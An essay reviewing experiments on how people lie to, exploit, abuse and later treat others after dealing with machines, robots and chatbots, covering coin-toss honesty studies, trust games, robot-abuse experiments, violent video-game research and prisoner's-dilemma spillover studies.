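Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, asked 468 students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times, usually at home, and paid them 2 Swiss francs (about 2 dollars) for each success they reported. Nobody else saw the coin. Some students reported to the experimenter in a Skype voice call or a text chat. Others called an automated system that played recordings of the experimenter's voice, or filled in an online form.

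Honest students would report successes half the time. If they misreport a share m of their losing tosses, the reported success rate p rises to 0.5 + 0.5m, so

m = 2p − 1.

| Channel | Listener | Successes reported | Losing tosses misreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice call | Person | 53.5% and 54.0% | 7.6% |
| Text chat | Person | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Automated voice | Machine | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| Online form | Machine | 62.0% and 61.3% | 23.4% |

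The researchers ran the call and the form twice, a year apart, with almost identical results. Students cheated about three times as much on the form as in the call. Voice explained little of this difference, since students who typed to a person were nearly as honest as those who spoke to one, and students who heard a recorded human voice cheated almost as much as those who used a form.

In all four groups, the experimenters knew every student's name but couldn't prove that any particular student had lied. They also paid the winnings in every group, so a lie cost the same people the same money. The groups differed in whether students were communicating with a person when they lied.

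Maréchal and colleagues think the students cared about what that person would think of them. A student who tells a stranger that she won nine tosses out of ten can expect to look dishonest, even if the stranger says nothing. An honest student wins eight or more of ten tosses only 5.5 percent of the time. Among students reporting to a person, 8.4 percent claimed such a result, compared with 20.9 percent of those reporting to a machine. More believable claims of six or seven wins were about equally common in both groups.

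Two earlier studies, however, found no significant difference in honesty between telephone and computer. Maréchal and colleagues, who cite them, point out that both studies changed the listener and the medium at the same time. But comparing their own call and form also changes both, and that comparison showed a large gap, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

A second experiment, with 380 new participants, examined who chooses to deal with a machine. Everyone first reported ten tosses under the same conditions, then chose between a call and a form for another round. About half chose each, but participants were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra success they had claimed in the first round. If a survey found that heavy users of chatbots were less honest than other people, the reason might therefore be that dishonest people seek out machines.

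### Exploiting a machine that cooperates

People might also treat machines badly because they expect machines to treat them badly. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) compares this explanation with another, that people take advantage of machines they expect to cooperate.

Their clearest evidence comes from a trust game with 403 participants. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player. The second player chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for the first player. Each point was worth 2 cents, so the selfish choice earned an extra 60 cents.

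First players trusted an AI about as often as a human (78 and 74 percent). Second players expected similar behaviour from both. But when the first player had trusted them, 75 percent of second players shared with a human, while only 34 percent shared with an AI.

Cooperation also fell in the prisoner's dilemma, from 49 percent with a human to 36 percent with an AI, and in Chicken, a game in which two selfish players both end up with nothing, from 69 to 56 percent. It hardly fell in Stag Hunt, from 86 to 80 percent, a difference that could be chance. In Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperative partner earns more than the partner but less than she would by cooperating. Few people gave up earnings to beat a machine, so rivalry can't be the main motive.

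These differences between games may help explain why Zhou and colleagues found almost no overall gap in strategic play. People take advantage of machines when they profit from it, but in many economic games cooperating is the profitable choice.

Karpus and colleagues designed one more game to rule out self-interest as the partner's reason for cooperating. In it, the partner took a risk for the participant with no prospect of earning more. Among participants who then had the last move, 43 percent of those playing with a human returned the kindness, compared with 22 percent of those playing with an AI. These figures are rough because only about 50 people faced each kind of partner at that stage. Those who exploited the AI reported much less guilt than those who exploited a human.

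The pattern is not universal. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues) compared 600 people in Japan, who played translated versions of the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, with the 604 Americans from the original experiments. Participants in Japan cooperated with AI as much as with humans, and felt much the same about exploiting either. The Americans felt bad about exploiting humans but not machines.

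This result surprised the researchers, who had predicted that people in Japan would exploit the AI too, though perhaps less. It could be because a larger share of people in Japan than in the United States believe that robots can experience emotions. But a survey of 50 studies found that people in Japan and Korea see robots less positively than people in Western countries do. The researchers collected the Japanese data in 2021, and the American data are older still, so neither group had yet used ChatGPT.

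### When a real person pays

Suppose the employee at the air-purifier firm falsely tells a supplier's chatbot that ten filters arrived broken, and the chatbot credits her 60 dollars. She wouldn't have told this lie to a clerk. She may have lied because nobody was watching, because she thought nobody would be harmed, or because she thinks she owes a machine nothing. She then learns that the supplier is a one-man business and that the 60 dollars comes out of the owner's pocket.

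If she lied because nobody was watching, this news should change little, because she still has nobody to lose face in front of. If she thought the lie was harmless, she should now be about as honest with the chatbot as with a clerk. The same should be true if she thinks she owes a machine nothing, because she still owes its owner the truth.

Concern about harm and a sense of obligation should lead to different behavior when a lie is harmless, such as a made-up excuse for replying late. Someone who cares only about harm should be as willing to tell that lie to a clerk as to a chatbot, while someone who believes she owes the truth to people but not to machines should tell it mainly to the chatbot.

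The most direct test of the harm explanation measured sharing instead of lying. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* describes an experiment with 1,198 people that varied what happened to the machine's winnings. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, participants in the dictator game shared almost twice as much with the machine when a real person would collect its money as when they had no information about who would receive it. Participants without information tended to assume whatever suited them. The experiment grew out of a review of more than 160 earlier studies, which differed drastically in what they did with the machine's winnings and what they told participants about it. Some of the selfishness in those studies may therefore reflect a reasonable belief that the money would go to nobody.

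People seem less concerned for an institution than for a person. When Karpus and colleagues repeated the trust game, they told half of the participants that the AI was earning money for the institution it represented, and these participants still readily exploited it. The researchers note that they did not test a case in which a particular person would lose out. The situation of a large retailer's customers is probably closer to the institutional case.

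But the Zurich students knew who was paying them and still cheated far more on the form, so knowing that a person pays can't be enough to make people honest. Being watched also seems to matter, and the watcher may not have to be human. *Human vs. algorithmic auditors* cites studies in which people cheated less in front of a robot or an on-screen character that signalled awareness of the situation than when alone, even though it couldn't intervene. The recorded voice in Zurich asked for the results but may not have seemed to notice anything, which could be why it didn't make students more honest.

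*AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation that does not depend on people feeling observed. Across four studies, customers were more inclined to behave unethically toward a machine than toward a person because they expected to feel less guilty afterwards. Beliefs about how well the machine could detect cheating did not explain the difference. Giving the machine humanlike features made customers behave better, which is equally consistent with people feeling they owe more to something that resembles a person and with people feeling observed by it.

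The machine's apparent status matters too. *Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters* compared AI agents presented as servants with those presented as partners. Customers were more likely to behave unethically toward the servants, and had more excuses for doing so. Both were machines, so the absence of a human can't explain the difference. This favours the view that people think they owe a servant less. However, four of the five studies relied on imagined scenarios, which can exaggerate effects. In the review by Zhou and colleagues, people held machines much less responsible than humans in imagined encounters (−0.630), but in live ones the gap was small and could have been chance (−0.188).

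People can behave worse with machines for more than one reason at once. In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo studied effort at work rather than honesty. They found that people who worked alongside robots performed worse than people who worked with other people, especially when the team shared its pay. They attributed this both to a lack of altruism toward robots and to a lack of social pressure from them.

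The employee's dishonesty has a victim but no human audience. Telling her who the victim is would therefore probably make her more honest, though not as honest as she is with a clerk. None of these experiments had people lie to a machine at the expense of an identified person.

### A lower standard, or the same standard for fewer beings

People can cheat machines without lowering their moral standards. A participant in the trust game might believe that it is wrong to take advantage of anyone who can be hurt by it, and that an AI can't be hurt. Taking the 100 points from an AI would then break no rule of hers. If she held both beliefs before the game and holds them just as firmly afterwards, her standard hasn't changed, though it applies to fewer beings than an observer might have assumed.

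Karpus and colleagues reason similarly. If people cooperated only to avoid hurting someone's feelings, they would have no qualms about exploiting an AI that has no feelings, and in many situations this might be rational. The researchers also suggest that a person who cooperates has presumably weighed her own interests and given something up, which calls for a sacrifice in return. If people think an AI merely does what its developers built it to do, its cooperation calls for no such sacrifice.

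This account predicts the low guilt of those who exploited the AI, since people seldom feel guilty about breaking a rule they think doesn't apply. The comparison with Japan also fits, because earlier studies found little or no difference between Japan and the United States in how much people cooperate with one another. If the two populations have similar standards for treating people, the gap in how they treat AI must come from what each thinks a machine is.

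The account can't explain the Zurich results, because the students were taking money from people whichever channel they used. Their conduct got worse because lying had become less embarrassing, which doesn't require a change of standard either. People also don't exclude machines completely. A third of second players gave up 60 cents to share with an AI. Zhou and colleagues mention an experiment with Cyberball, an on-screen ball-tossing game, in which participants made up for the exclusion of a computer-controlled player, though less than people do for an excluded human.

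A more serious difficulty is that people may decide whose losses matter according to what benefits them. Participants who didn't know where the machine's money went tended to assume that they weren't hurting anyone. The employee can likewise assume, without checking, that no one loses money on a chatbot's refunds. She would still condemn taking 60 dollars from a small trader, and she may sincerely believe that she hasn't done it. This resembles the moral wiggle room of people who prefer not to know whom their choice will hurt. If she made this assumption habitually, the trader would lose as much money as if her moral standard had fallen.

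Ratings of wrongdoing could show whether people are lowering their moral standards or only applying them to fewer beings. Researchers would ask people how wrong it is to make a false refund claim to a clerk, to a chatbot whose owner pays, and to a chatbot when nobody pays, then ask again after months of dealing with such systems. People who apply the same standards to fewer beings should continue to excuse only the lie for which nobody pays. People whose standards are falling would become more tolerant of lying to the clerk. The experiments above mostly measured choices, guilt and concern about other people's opinions, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

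The defence that people apply the same standard to fewer beings also assumes that they can tell whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. This is getting harder on the phone and online. Karpus and colleagues warn that people who can't be sure whether a partner is human may start to exploit human partners.

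## Cruelty to robots and chatbots

People who cheat a machine usually gain something, such as a refund or a few extra points. A man who kicks a delivery robot gains nothing, and neither does the employee at the air-purifier firm when she swears at her agent for being slow. Even if the machine feels nothing and nobody seems to be harmed, the worry is that people who behave like this get used to cruelty and become harsher with one another.

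In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant thought that people have moral duties only to other people, yet he condemned cruelty to animals because "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men" (quoted in The Conversation, 2019). Kate Darling of the MIT Media Lab has used this argument to propose some legal protection for social robots, which are built for roles such as companionship and care. Selinger calls the proposal radical in *How we treat animals will inform our future with robots*. The Montréal Declaration, a statement of principles for developing AI, takes a milder position. According to *Could social robots make us kinder or crueller to humans and animals?* by Coghlan, Vetere and colleagues, it opposes technology that encourages cruelty to robots that look and act like people or animals.

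The argument against cruelty to robots is that people respond to a lifelike robot somewhat as they would to a creature that can suffer, and that being cruel to it anyway dulls their sympathy, which leads them to treat other people worse. If all of this is true, cruelty to a robot is wrong even though the robot feels nothing.

The argument matters more for robots than for animals. Beating a dog hurts the dog, so it would be wrong even if it didn't affect the owner's character. If a robot can't be hurt, the only objections to beating it are the effect on people and the damage to someone's property. Coghlan and colleagues call the idea of such an effect "controversial and underexplored". Sweeney critically examines the Kantian claim as one of four arguments for restricting violence towards robots on the grounds that it indirectly harms society.

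### Harming a robot on instruction

In *Robot Abuse*, Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005) repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment to test how far people treat a robot like a person. In Milgram's studies of 1961 and 1962, an experimenter told participants to teach word pairs to a learner and to give him a stronger electric shock after each mistake. The learner was an actor who received no shocks but protested more and more. In the Dutch version, a robot with a moving face and arms took his place. As the voltage rose, it shook harder, begged the participant to stop and complained in a synthetic voice that the shocks hurt.

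All 20 participants, who were students or employees of a technical university, went up to the maximum of 450 volts. They showed compassion for the robot but always continued when the experimenter urged them to.

Bartneck and colleagues compared this result with 40 percent in Milgram's experiment. Some readers may remember a figure closer to two thirds. Both figures are correct, because Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) lists the results.

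| Version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, cries out | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| Robot as learner (2005) | 20 of 20 (100%) |

The Dutch researchers copied the version with the learner in the same room, so 40 percent is the right comparison. Even compared with 62.5 percent, a result of 20 out of 20 would be hard to explain by chance.

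A bigger problem is that Bartneck and colleagues had no group that shocked a person. They compared their Dutch participants with Milgram's 40 Americans, tested more than four decades earlier. The two groups therefore differed in country and period as well as in whether the learner was a robot or a person, and some of the Dutch participants may have heard of Milgram's experiment.

The experiment also probably didn't measure cruelty. When Milgram let participants choose the voltage, only one in 40 went to the maximum. In the other versions, people mostly went that far because someone told them to, and the same is probably true of the people who shocked the robot. The result suggests that people resist an order to hurt a robot less than an order to hurt a person, but not that they would hurt a robot without being told to.

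*Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) mentions a similar result from Mel Slater and colleagues, who used a virtual character as the learner. Although participants knew nothing real was happening, 3 of the 20 stopped before the highest voltage.

Since everyone had gone to the maximum with the robot, Bartneck and Hu next asked people to do something harder. They gave 25 design students a small crawling robot that moves towards light. For 14 students, they set its sensors so that it found the light easily. For the other 11, they set one sensor badly, which made the robot look stupid. Each student guided the robot with a flashlight for three minutes. A laptop then displayed a message to every student that the robot had not become intelligent enough. The experimenter handed the student a hammer and told them to kill the robot.

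Students hit the stupid robot about three times as often as the smart one. Bartneck and Hu speculate that the smart robot seemed more alive, but it may have just seemed more expensive. The number of blows is also a poor measure of cruelty, because a student who pitied the robot might have hit it once, very hard, to get it over with, while another might have tapped it repeatedly to avoid smashing it. Bartneck and Hu saw both patterns on video.

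Hesitation would have been better evidence of sympathy, but the researchers couldn't measure it because a camera fault lost the sound from two thirds of the sessions. Some of the students' remarks do suggest sympathy. One student said that the robot was innocent, and another called the task inhumane. In the few usable recordings, almost all of the students giggled or laughed. One of Milgram's participants also remembered doing so under the strain.

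Bartneck and Keijsers later conceded in *The morality of abusing a robot* (2020) that the hammer experiment may have measured obedience rather than abuse. Both experiments are consistent with people responding to a robot somewhat as they would to a creature that can suffer, but the response was weak enough that an experimenter could persuade people to override it.

### Who abuses machines unprompted

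Outside the laboratory, people mistreat robots without being told to. *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (Tan, Vázquez and colleagues, 2018) reviews several field studies, many of them about children. The abuse often starts as curiosity, when someone blocks a sensor or hits a bumper to see what the robot will do, and then gets rougher. Robots have had little success talking children out of it, so one group of researchers programmed a robot to escape by moving closer to nearby adults. This makes sense if children hold back when adults are watching. In a study that The Conversation mentions, some children insulted, kicked and punched a robot in a shopping mall when their parents weren't there.

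Children may bully a robot for fun, or because others are doing it, even when they believe it can feel pain or stress. This casts doubt on the hope that lifelike robots will bring out people's kindness. It also complicates Kant's argument, because children who torment something they believe can suffer may have had little sympathy to begin with.

Most people don't abuse robots. Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela (2018), in *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*, cite estimates ranging from 8 percent of people for physical abuse to just under half for verbal aggression. They wanted to know whether people who abuse robots are also abusive elsewhere.

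One study compared 20 Twitter users who had sent an abusive message to one of two humanlike robots, Bina48 and Sophia, with 20 who had sent a harmless one. It covered 50 other tweets by each user, 25 from before the message and 25 from after it. A tweet counted as abusive if it was dehumanising, which included sexual objectification, racism, threats and calling someone stupid. Among users who had abused a robot, 15 percent of these other tweets were abusive, compared with 3 percent among the rest.

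This difference is large, but it can't show that abusing a robot makes people cruel. The researchers suggest that the abusive users may instead have had lasting antisocial tendencies, or may have been going through a difficult period and lashing out at everyone, including robots. Half of the tweets also came before the message to the robot, so that message can't have caused them. Strait and colleagues combined the earlier and later tweets into one figure for each user, so their result doesn't show whether anyone became more abusive afterwards.

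Even a rise after the message would be hard to interpret, because a person might insult a robot when their mood is already getting worse. The Zurich coin-toss experiments raised a similar problem, because participants who seemed less honest were more likely to choose the machine.

Much less is known about insults to chatbots and voice assistants. In 2017, journalists reported that Siri, Alexa and similar assistants answered insults and sexual demands coyly or submissively, and the companies then made the replies firmer. Lima and Morisseau point out in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (2025) that nobody outside the companies knows how common such insults are, because the companies don't release the conversations. The insults are also hard to interpret, since some people insult an assistant as a joke or to let off steam.

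Lima and Morisseau discuss an older study by Antonella De Angeli and Sheryl Brahnam of conversations with a chatbot called Jabberwacky. Users insulted it more often and more aggressively than people insult one another, but De Angeli and Brahnam concluded that the users knew their words were harmless. If that is right, the employee who swears at her agent may be acting more like someone swearing at a jammed printer than at a person. The comparison isn't exact, because the insults to Jabberwacky also differed from the curses people direct at broken tools.

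### What witnesses feel and copy

People often feel uncomfortable when they watch someone mistreat a robot. Tan and colleagues had 48 people each learn Braille letters alongside an actor posing as another participant. Each time the actor made a mistake, he took out his frustration on Cozmo, a small toy robot on the table. He began by insulting it and ended by knocking it over.

Forty-five of the 48 set the robot upright again. Thirty-eight of them did so in front of the actor, after about seven seconds on average. Twenty-seven said something to discourage him, but nobody told him outright to stop. One of the firmest remarks was "You probably shouldn't do that".

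People most often said they set the robot upright because they felt bad for it, but they also wanted it to work, thought that the experiment needed it, or liked things tidy. Setting a toy upright is easy and safe, so the 94 percent figure is weak evidence of what people would do for a robot if helping were difficult or risky.

In some sessions the robot responded to the abuse with sad and angry behaviour, and in others it went blank for 15 seconds. Unexpectedly, participants found the blank robot more upsetting. The researchers suggest that an angry robot may have looked able to defend itself, and a few participants found its noises annoying.

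A robot's appearance may also affect how people react to its mistreatment. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed 201 people one of three short videos of people mistreating a robot. Viewers reported more anger on average when the robot was humanoid (4.1) or walked on two legs (4.2) than when it looked like a spider (3.0). But the mistreatment also differed. In the spider video, a person pulled the robot's legs off one by one, while in the other two, people kicked and shoved the robots and laughed at them. Viewers may have been reacting partly to the laughter.

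*Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports how viewers explained their reactions. Its sample matches the 2025 paper's, down to the average age, so the two papers should count as one experiment. People who saw the more humanlike robots often judged the person doing the kicking. "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" one asked. Others feared that someone who mistreats a humanoid robot will eventually mistreat an animal or a person.

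These viewers made two different claims. Some asked whether the kicker would also bully a child, taking the abuse as a sign of what he is already like, and the Twitter study gives that some support. Others feared that he would move on to people, which implies, as Kant argued, that abuse changes him. Their answers show that the Kantian argument comes naturally to people, not that it is true.

Bartneck and Keijsers compared how people judge the abuse of robots and of humans. They used a film in which special-effects artists had turned an actor into a convincing robot, along with the original footage of the actor. One group watched people insult, kick and finally shoot at the man, and another group watched them do the same to the robot. On a scale from 1 ("forbidden") to 7 ("required"), viewers rated the treatment of the man at 2.40 on average and that of the robot at 2.53, a difference that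 could easily be due to chance.

The result is less solid than it looks, because the researchers left out 39 people who knew the film or found it unrealistic. Including them widened the gap to 0.20 and brought it close to statistical significance. Even so, viewers clearly disapproved of the abuse of the robot. The review by Zhou and colleagues found that people on average show less moral concern when they deal with machines themselves, so they may condemn conduct in others that they allow themselves.

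People can disapprove of robot abuse without treating the robot as an equal. Viewers of the film were more tolerant when the man fought back (3.74) than when the robot did (2.99). Bartneck and Keijsers compare this with a study in which a robot protested while an experimenter shut it in a closet. Just over half of the 15-year-olds in that study thought it wrong to harm the robot, but fewer than one in ten objected to owning and selling it. Many people likewise think it wrong to harm animals but acceptable to own and sell them.

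Witnesses may also copy what they see. The sponsored Times Higher Education article *Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment* (2026) summarises video experiments that Taeshik Gong published in 2025. Some customers who saw another customer mistreat a service robot came to regard such rudeness as normal. Others felt for the robot and behaved more considerately. Their reaction depended partly on how humanlike the robot was and how much being moral mattered to their self-image.

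If people copy rudeness in this way, robot abuse could make them treat one another worse even without dulling anyone's sympathy. A customer who sees that nobody minds when people shout at the robot waiter may decide that shouting is acceptable in that restaurant. Gong thinks the rudeness may then spread to human staff, but this is conjecture, not a finding.

Lima and Morisseau make a related point about voice assistants with female voices. If a man insults one in front of other people, they may hear the insult as a remark about women, either as a joke among friends or as a normal way to talk. If he is alone, he isn't setting an example for anyone.

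### Does abusing a machine dull sympathy?

To test whether abusing machines makes people treat each other worse, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to abuse a machine and others to treat it neutrally, then observe how both groups treat human beings. None of the studies above did this. Bartneck and his co-authors had people harm robots but didn't test how they behaved towards people afterwards. Strait and colleagues looked at conduct towards people but didn't assign participants to groups. In 2025, Lima and Morisseau saw little evidence that abuse of AI assistants carries over to how people treat one another, and they called for controlled experiments and long-term studies.

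Bartneck and Keijsers explain why experiments on robot abuse are hard to run. Ethics boards may object to making participants abusive. People who know they are being watched want to make a good impression and seldom bully a robot spontaneously. Advanced robots are too expensive to break, and people may not react to cheap ones as they would to a lifelike machine.

Using chatbots avoids the expense of repairing damaged robots. But as in Milgram's experiments, an experimenter who orders people to be abusive takes on some of the responsibility, so they can feel that the abuse wasn't really their doing. This abuse might harden them less than abuse they had chosen.

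A study could avoid this problem by varying how the chatbot responds. For half of the participants, it would continue the conversation however much they insulted it, and for the other half, it would end the conversation after the first insult. The first group would probably become more abusive without being told to. If they were then harsher when criticising a stranger's work, for example, that would be the first real evidence for the hardening effect. If they weren't, the Kantian argument would look weaker, at least for short exposures.

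Such an experiment would need to hide its purpose well. In *The Game Within the Game*, Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2024) told some participants that the researchers hoped to show that violent video games make people aggressive, and told others that the researchers expected no effect. Habitual players in the first group appeared less aggressive than those in the second. Regular chatbot users might react similarly if they thought a study was meant to make them look bad.

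### The comparison with violent video games

Violent video games are the closest well-studied comparison. Like abusing a robot, playing them lets people act cruelly towards something that appears to suffer but doesn't. Both sides of the debate over their effects have published long-term studies and pooled analyses, so the evidence is far better than it is for robots.

In *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018) came closest to the kind of experiment needed to answer the robot question. They randomly assigned 90 adults who rarely played video games to play *Grand Theft Auto V* (a violent game about criminals), *The Sims 3* (a peaceful simulation of everyday life) or no game for two months. Those who stayed in the game groups played for a little over 30 hours on average.

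The researchers took 52 measures of aggression, empathy and other traits before and after the two months, including a questionnaire on moral disengagement, the readiness to excuse one's own wrongdoing. They found no significant changes, either right after that period or two months later. By the end, though, each group had fewer than 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

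*Exploring the impact of violence in video games* (Roy and Coll, 2024) describes another experiment, which tested sympathy directly. Lukas Lengersdorff and colleagues had inexperienced male players play a violent game for a few weeks. Afterwards, neither the men's behaviour nor their brain activity showed a weaker response to other people's pain. This is the best available evidence against the claim that acting out cruelty dulls sympathy, although the experiment covered only men and violence against game characters.

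Studies that follow young people for longer find a very small link between violent games and later aggression. Prescott and colleagues calculated a correlation of r = 0.078, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, and considered it meaningful. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020) pooled 28 samples, with about 21,000 young people in total, and found a correlation of 0.059. In the studies that followed more of the recommended research practices, such as using a standardised measure of aggression, the correlation was only 0.012 and could have been due to chance.

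The two overall figures are nearly the same, so most of the disagreement is about what such a small number means. A correlation of 0.078 accounts for about 0.6 percent of the differences in aggression between young people (0.078 × 0.078 ≈ 0.006). Drummond and colleagues decided in advance to treat anything below 0.10 as too small to matter, because flaws in the studies could produce a link of that size on their own. They admit that this threshold is open to dispute. One reviewer argued for about 0.04 and another for about 0.2.

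Researchers on the other side argue that small effects can still matter, especially if they build up over time. Craig Anderson and colleagues concluded from a pooled analysis that violent games are a cause of aggression and reduce empathy. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* describes their analysis as the most comprehensive so far. On this view, a null result such as that of Kühn and colleagues is unsurprising, because some studies will always miss a small effect.

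The idea that the effect builds up has less support. If it did build up, longer studies should find stronger links, but Drummond and colleagues found slightly weaker ones. In 2026, Zhaojun Teng and Brad Bushman reanalysed a study of Czech adolescents and argued that much of the cumulative effect might have occurred before the study began. The original researchers replied in Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026), *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*. They had followed the adolescents for two years from the age of 11 and would have expected a cumulative effect to show. Their results varied somewhat with how they scored the violence in a game, but no version consistently supported the theory that games make players more aggressive.

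Lacko and colleagues also cite evidence on the last step of the Kantian argument, that duller sympathy leads people to treat others worse. In pooled studies, the correlation between empathy and aggression is only about −0.10, so differences in empathy account for around 1 percent of the differences in aggression. Suppose that months of insulting chatbots lowered someone's empathy by half a standard deviation, a substantial drop. Even if the whole correlation were causal, her aggression would rise by only about 0.05 standard deviations (0.5 × 0.10).

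This makes a large rise in violence unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a rise in milder ill-treatment, which measures of aggression would mostly miss. A person with less sympathy might never hit or threaten anyone but be slower to notice that a colleague is upset, or less inclined to help.

Games are also an imperfect stand-in for robots and chatbots. A player knows he is inside a story with its own rules, whereas someone who kicks a robot in the street makes the same movement that would hurt a dog. Chatbot use resembles ordinary behavior even more closely. The employee at the air-purifier firm may insult her agent and, a minute later, message a colleague in a nearly identical window. Lima and Morisseau suggest that such similar interfaces may blur the difference between the two. If habits of speech carry over between settings, they are more likely to do so here than between a game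 and the street. However, a player may spend dozens of hours on simulated violence, while most people who insult a chatbot probably do so only occasionally.

### Whether the cruelty would be wrong anyway

If abusing machines did not affect how people treat one another, Kant's argument would give no reason to object to it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whose view Bartneck and Keijsers summarise, argues that cruelty to a robot can be wrong even then, because of what it expresses about the person's character. For example, a man who enjoys making a robot beg for mercy shows something ugly about himself, even if he is courteous to other people.

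Sparrow's argument doesn't require evidence of later harm, but it depends on what the person thinks he is doing. In 2015, the robotics company Boston Dynamics released a video in which employees kicked a four-legged robot to show that it could keep its balance. Many viewers found this abusive, and the company later added a disclaimer to its videos saying that the robot wasn't harmed. The kicks looked cruel, but the employees were testing the robot, so the kicks were weak evidence about their characters.

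The Kantian argument also leaves open how strong the response should be. If the effect on people is real but as small as the one in the video-game studies, it gives everyone a slight reason to be polite to machines but hardly justifies a law. The Conversation suggests that laws against cruelty to robots may be excessive in a liberal society, but recommends that people keep watching how robots influence them.

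Gentler measures may also backfire. In 2024, Amazon's Italian branch and the charity ActionAid released a feature that lets Alexa answer sexist insults by explaining why they are harmful. Lima and Morisseau warn that people may feel lectured by a machine and become more abusive. An assistant that stopped responding might avoid this, but in the experiment by Tan and colleagues, the robot that went blank upset witnesses more than the one that showed anger.

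## Whether conduct with machines carries over to people

The experiments on robot abuse didn't test how participants treated people afterwards, but researchers have tested this for milder conduct. They gave people a partner for a game or a small job, described the partner as a machine or as a person, and then introduced someone new. Participants mostly treated the new person a little worse if their partner had been described as a machine, though researchers defined "worse" differently across experiments.

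### Ten rounds with a bot, then ten with a person

In the largest of these projects, a pair of experiments by Harrell and Traeger, 4,171 people played the prisoner's dilemma with a program described as a bot or a person, and then with a new human partner. Each game lasted ten rounds, though players didn't know this in advance, and the researchers recorded 83,411 decisions. In every round, both players chose between two colours, one of which meant cooperating, and then saw the other's choice and what they had earned. One round picked at random decided a bonus of 1 to 4 dollars.

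Each of the program's four strategies gave participants a different reason to cooperate or defect. Typical payoffs are 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, if only one player defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other. With these payoffs, someone who made the same choice in all ten rounds would have earned the following totals.

| First partner's strategy | Points for always cooperating | Points for always defecting |
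|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat (cooperates first, then copies) | 30 | 14 |
| Always cooperates | 30 | 50 |
| Always defects | 0 | 10 |
| Chooses at random | about 15 | about 30 |

Of the four, only tit for tat rewards cooperation. A participant who defects in the first round gets 5 points, but the program defects in the second, and if both keep defecting, they each earn 1 point per round from then on.

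Participants cooperated less with the new person if they had started with a supposed bot (the partner-type effect). Their odds of cooperating (the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting) were 0.48 times those of people who had started with a supposed person in the first experiment (2,053 participants) and 0.74 times in the second (2,118 participants). Someone who would otherwise cooperate half of the time would do so about 32 percent of the time by the first estimate and 43 percent by the second.

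The estimate from the second experiment is more trustworthy. In the first, Harrell and Traeger matched people from the same group, so two people who had both started with a bot could make each other less cooperative. People who had started with a bot also had more doubt than others that their new partner was real, which alone could have made them less cooperative. In the second experiment, they matched people regardless of group, and this difference in doubt disappeared.

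The first partner's behaviour also affected cooperation with the new person. In the second experiment, the initial odds of cooperating were 1.93 times as high after tit for tat as after random play, and 1.60 times as high after a partner that always cooperated. Participants whose first partner had always defected began much like those whose partner had played randomly, but their cooperation then fell and was clearly lower by the fourth round. These effects were about as strong when the first partner was a supposed bot as when it was a supposed person.

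Since the two effects were largely independent, their odds can be multiplied. For example, take someone who would cooperate half of the time at the start of the second game if her first partner had been a "person" playing at random. The figures from the second experiment imply roughly these chances for her:

| First partner's behaviour | Described as a person | Described as a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 43% |
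| Always cooperated | 62% | 54% |
| Tit for tat | 66% | 59% |

A bot that returned cooperation left people more cooperative than a "person" who played at random, but less cooperative than a "person" who played like the bot. The benefit was gone by about the fifth round after a tit-for-tat partner and by the third after a partner that always cooperated, but the damage from a partner that always defected lasted until the game ended.

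These estimates adjust for how much each participant cooperated in the first game. People generally cooperated less with bots, so someone who cooperated six times with a bot was probably more cooperative by nature than someone who cooperated six times with a supposed person. The adjustment therefore probably makes the effect of partner type look smaller than it was.

### What the players may have learned

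A partner's conduct could affect how people treat the next person without changing their moral standards. Tit for tat seems to have helped more than unconditional cooperation, even though unconditional cooperation is kinder. This would make sense if people carried over a lesson about which behavior benefits them, because tit for tat punishes defection and unconditional cooperation does not. Likewise, someone who has just lost money to a constant defector may defect against the next person only to protect herself, and could still think it wrong to defect against someone who cooperates.

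The partner-type effect is harder to explain as a lesson about payoffs, because the payoffs and strategies were the same under both labels. Harrell and Traeger suspected a loss of empathy. In the second experiment, they asked participants before the first game how compassionate they felt toward their partner and how hard they were trying to see things from the partner's point of view. People who expected a bot scored almost a point lower. Participants with lower scores later cooperated less with the new person, and adjusting for the scores moved the odds ratio from 0.74 to 0.82. Empathy could therefore explain only part of the effect, and perhaps less than this change suggests, because naturally compassionate people may feel more for any partner and also cooperate more with everyone.

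Another possible explanation the researchers mention is that switching from a machine to a person made the new partner seem less predictable, and people tend to be careful with an unpredictable partner. Only the bot group made this switch, while everyone else went from one supposed person to another.

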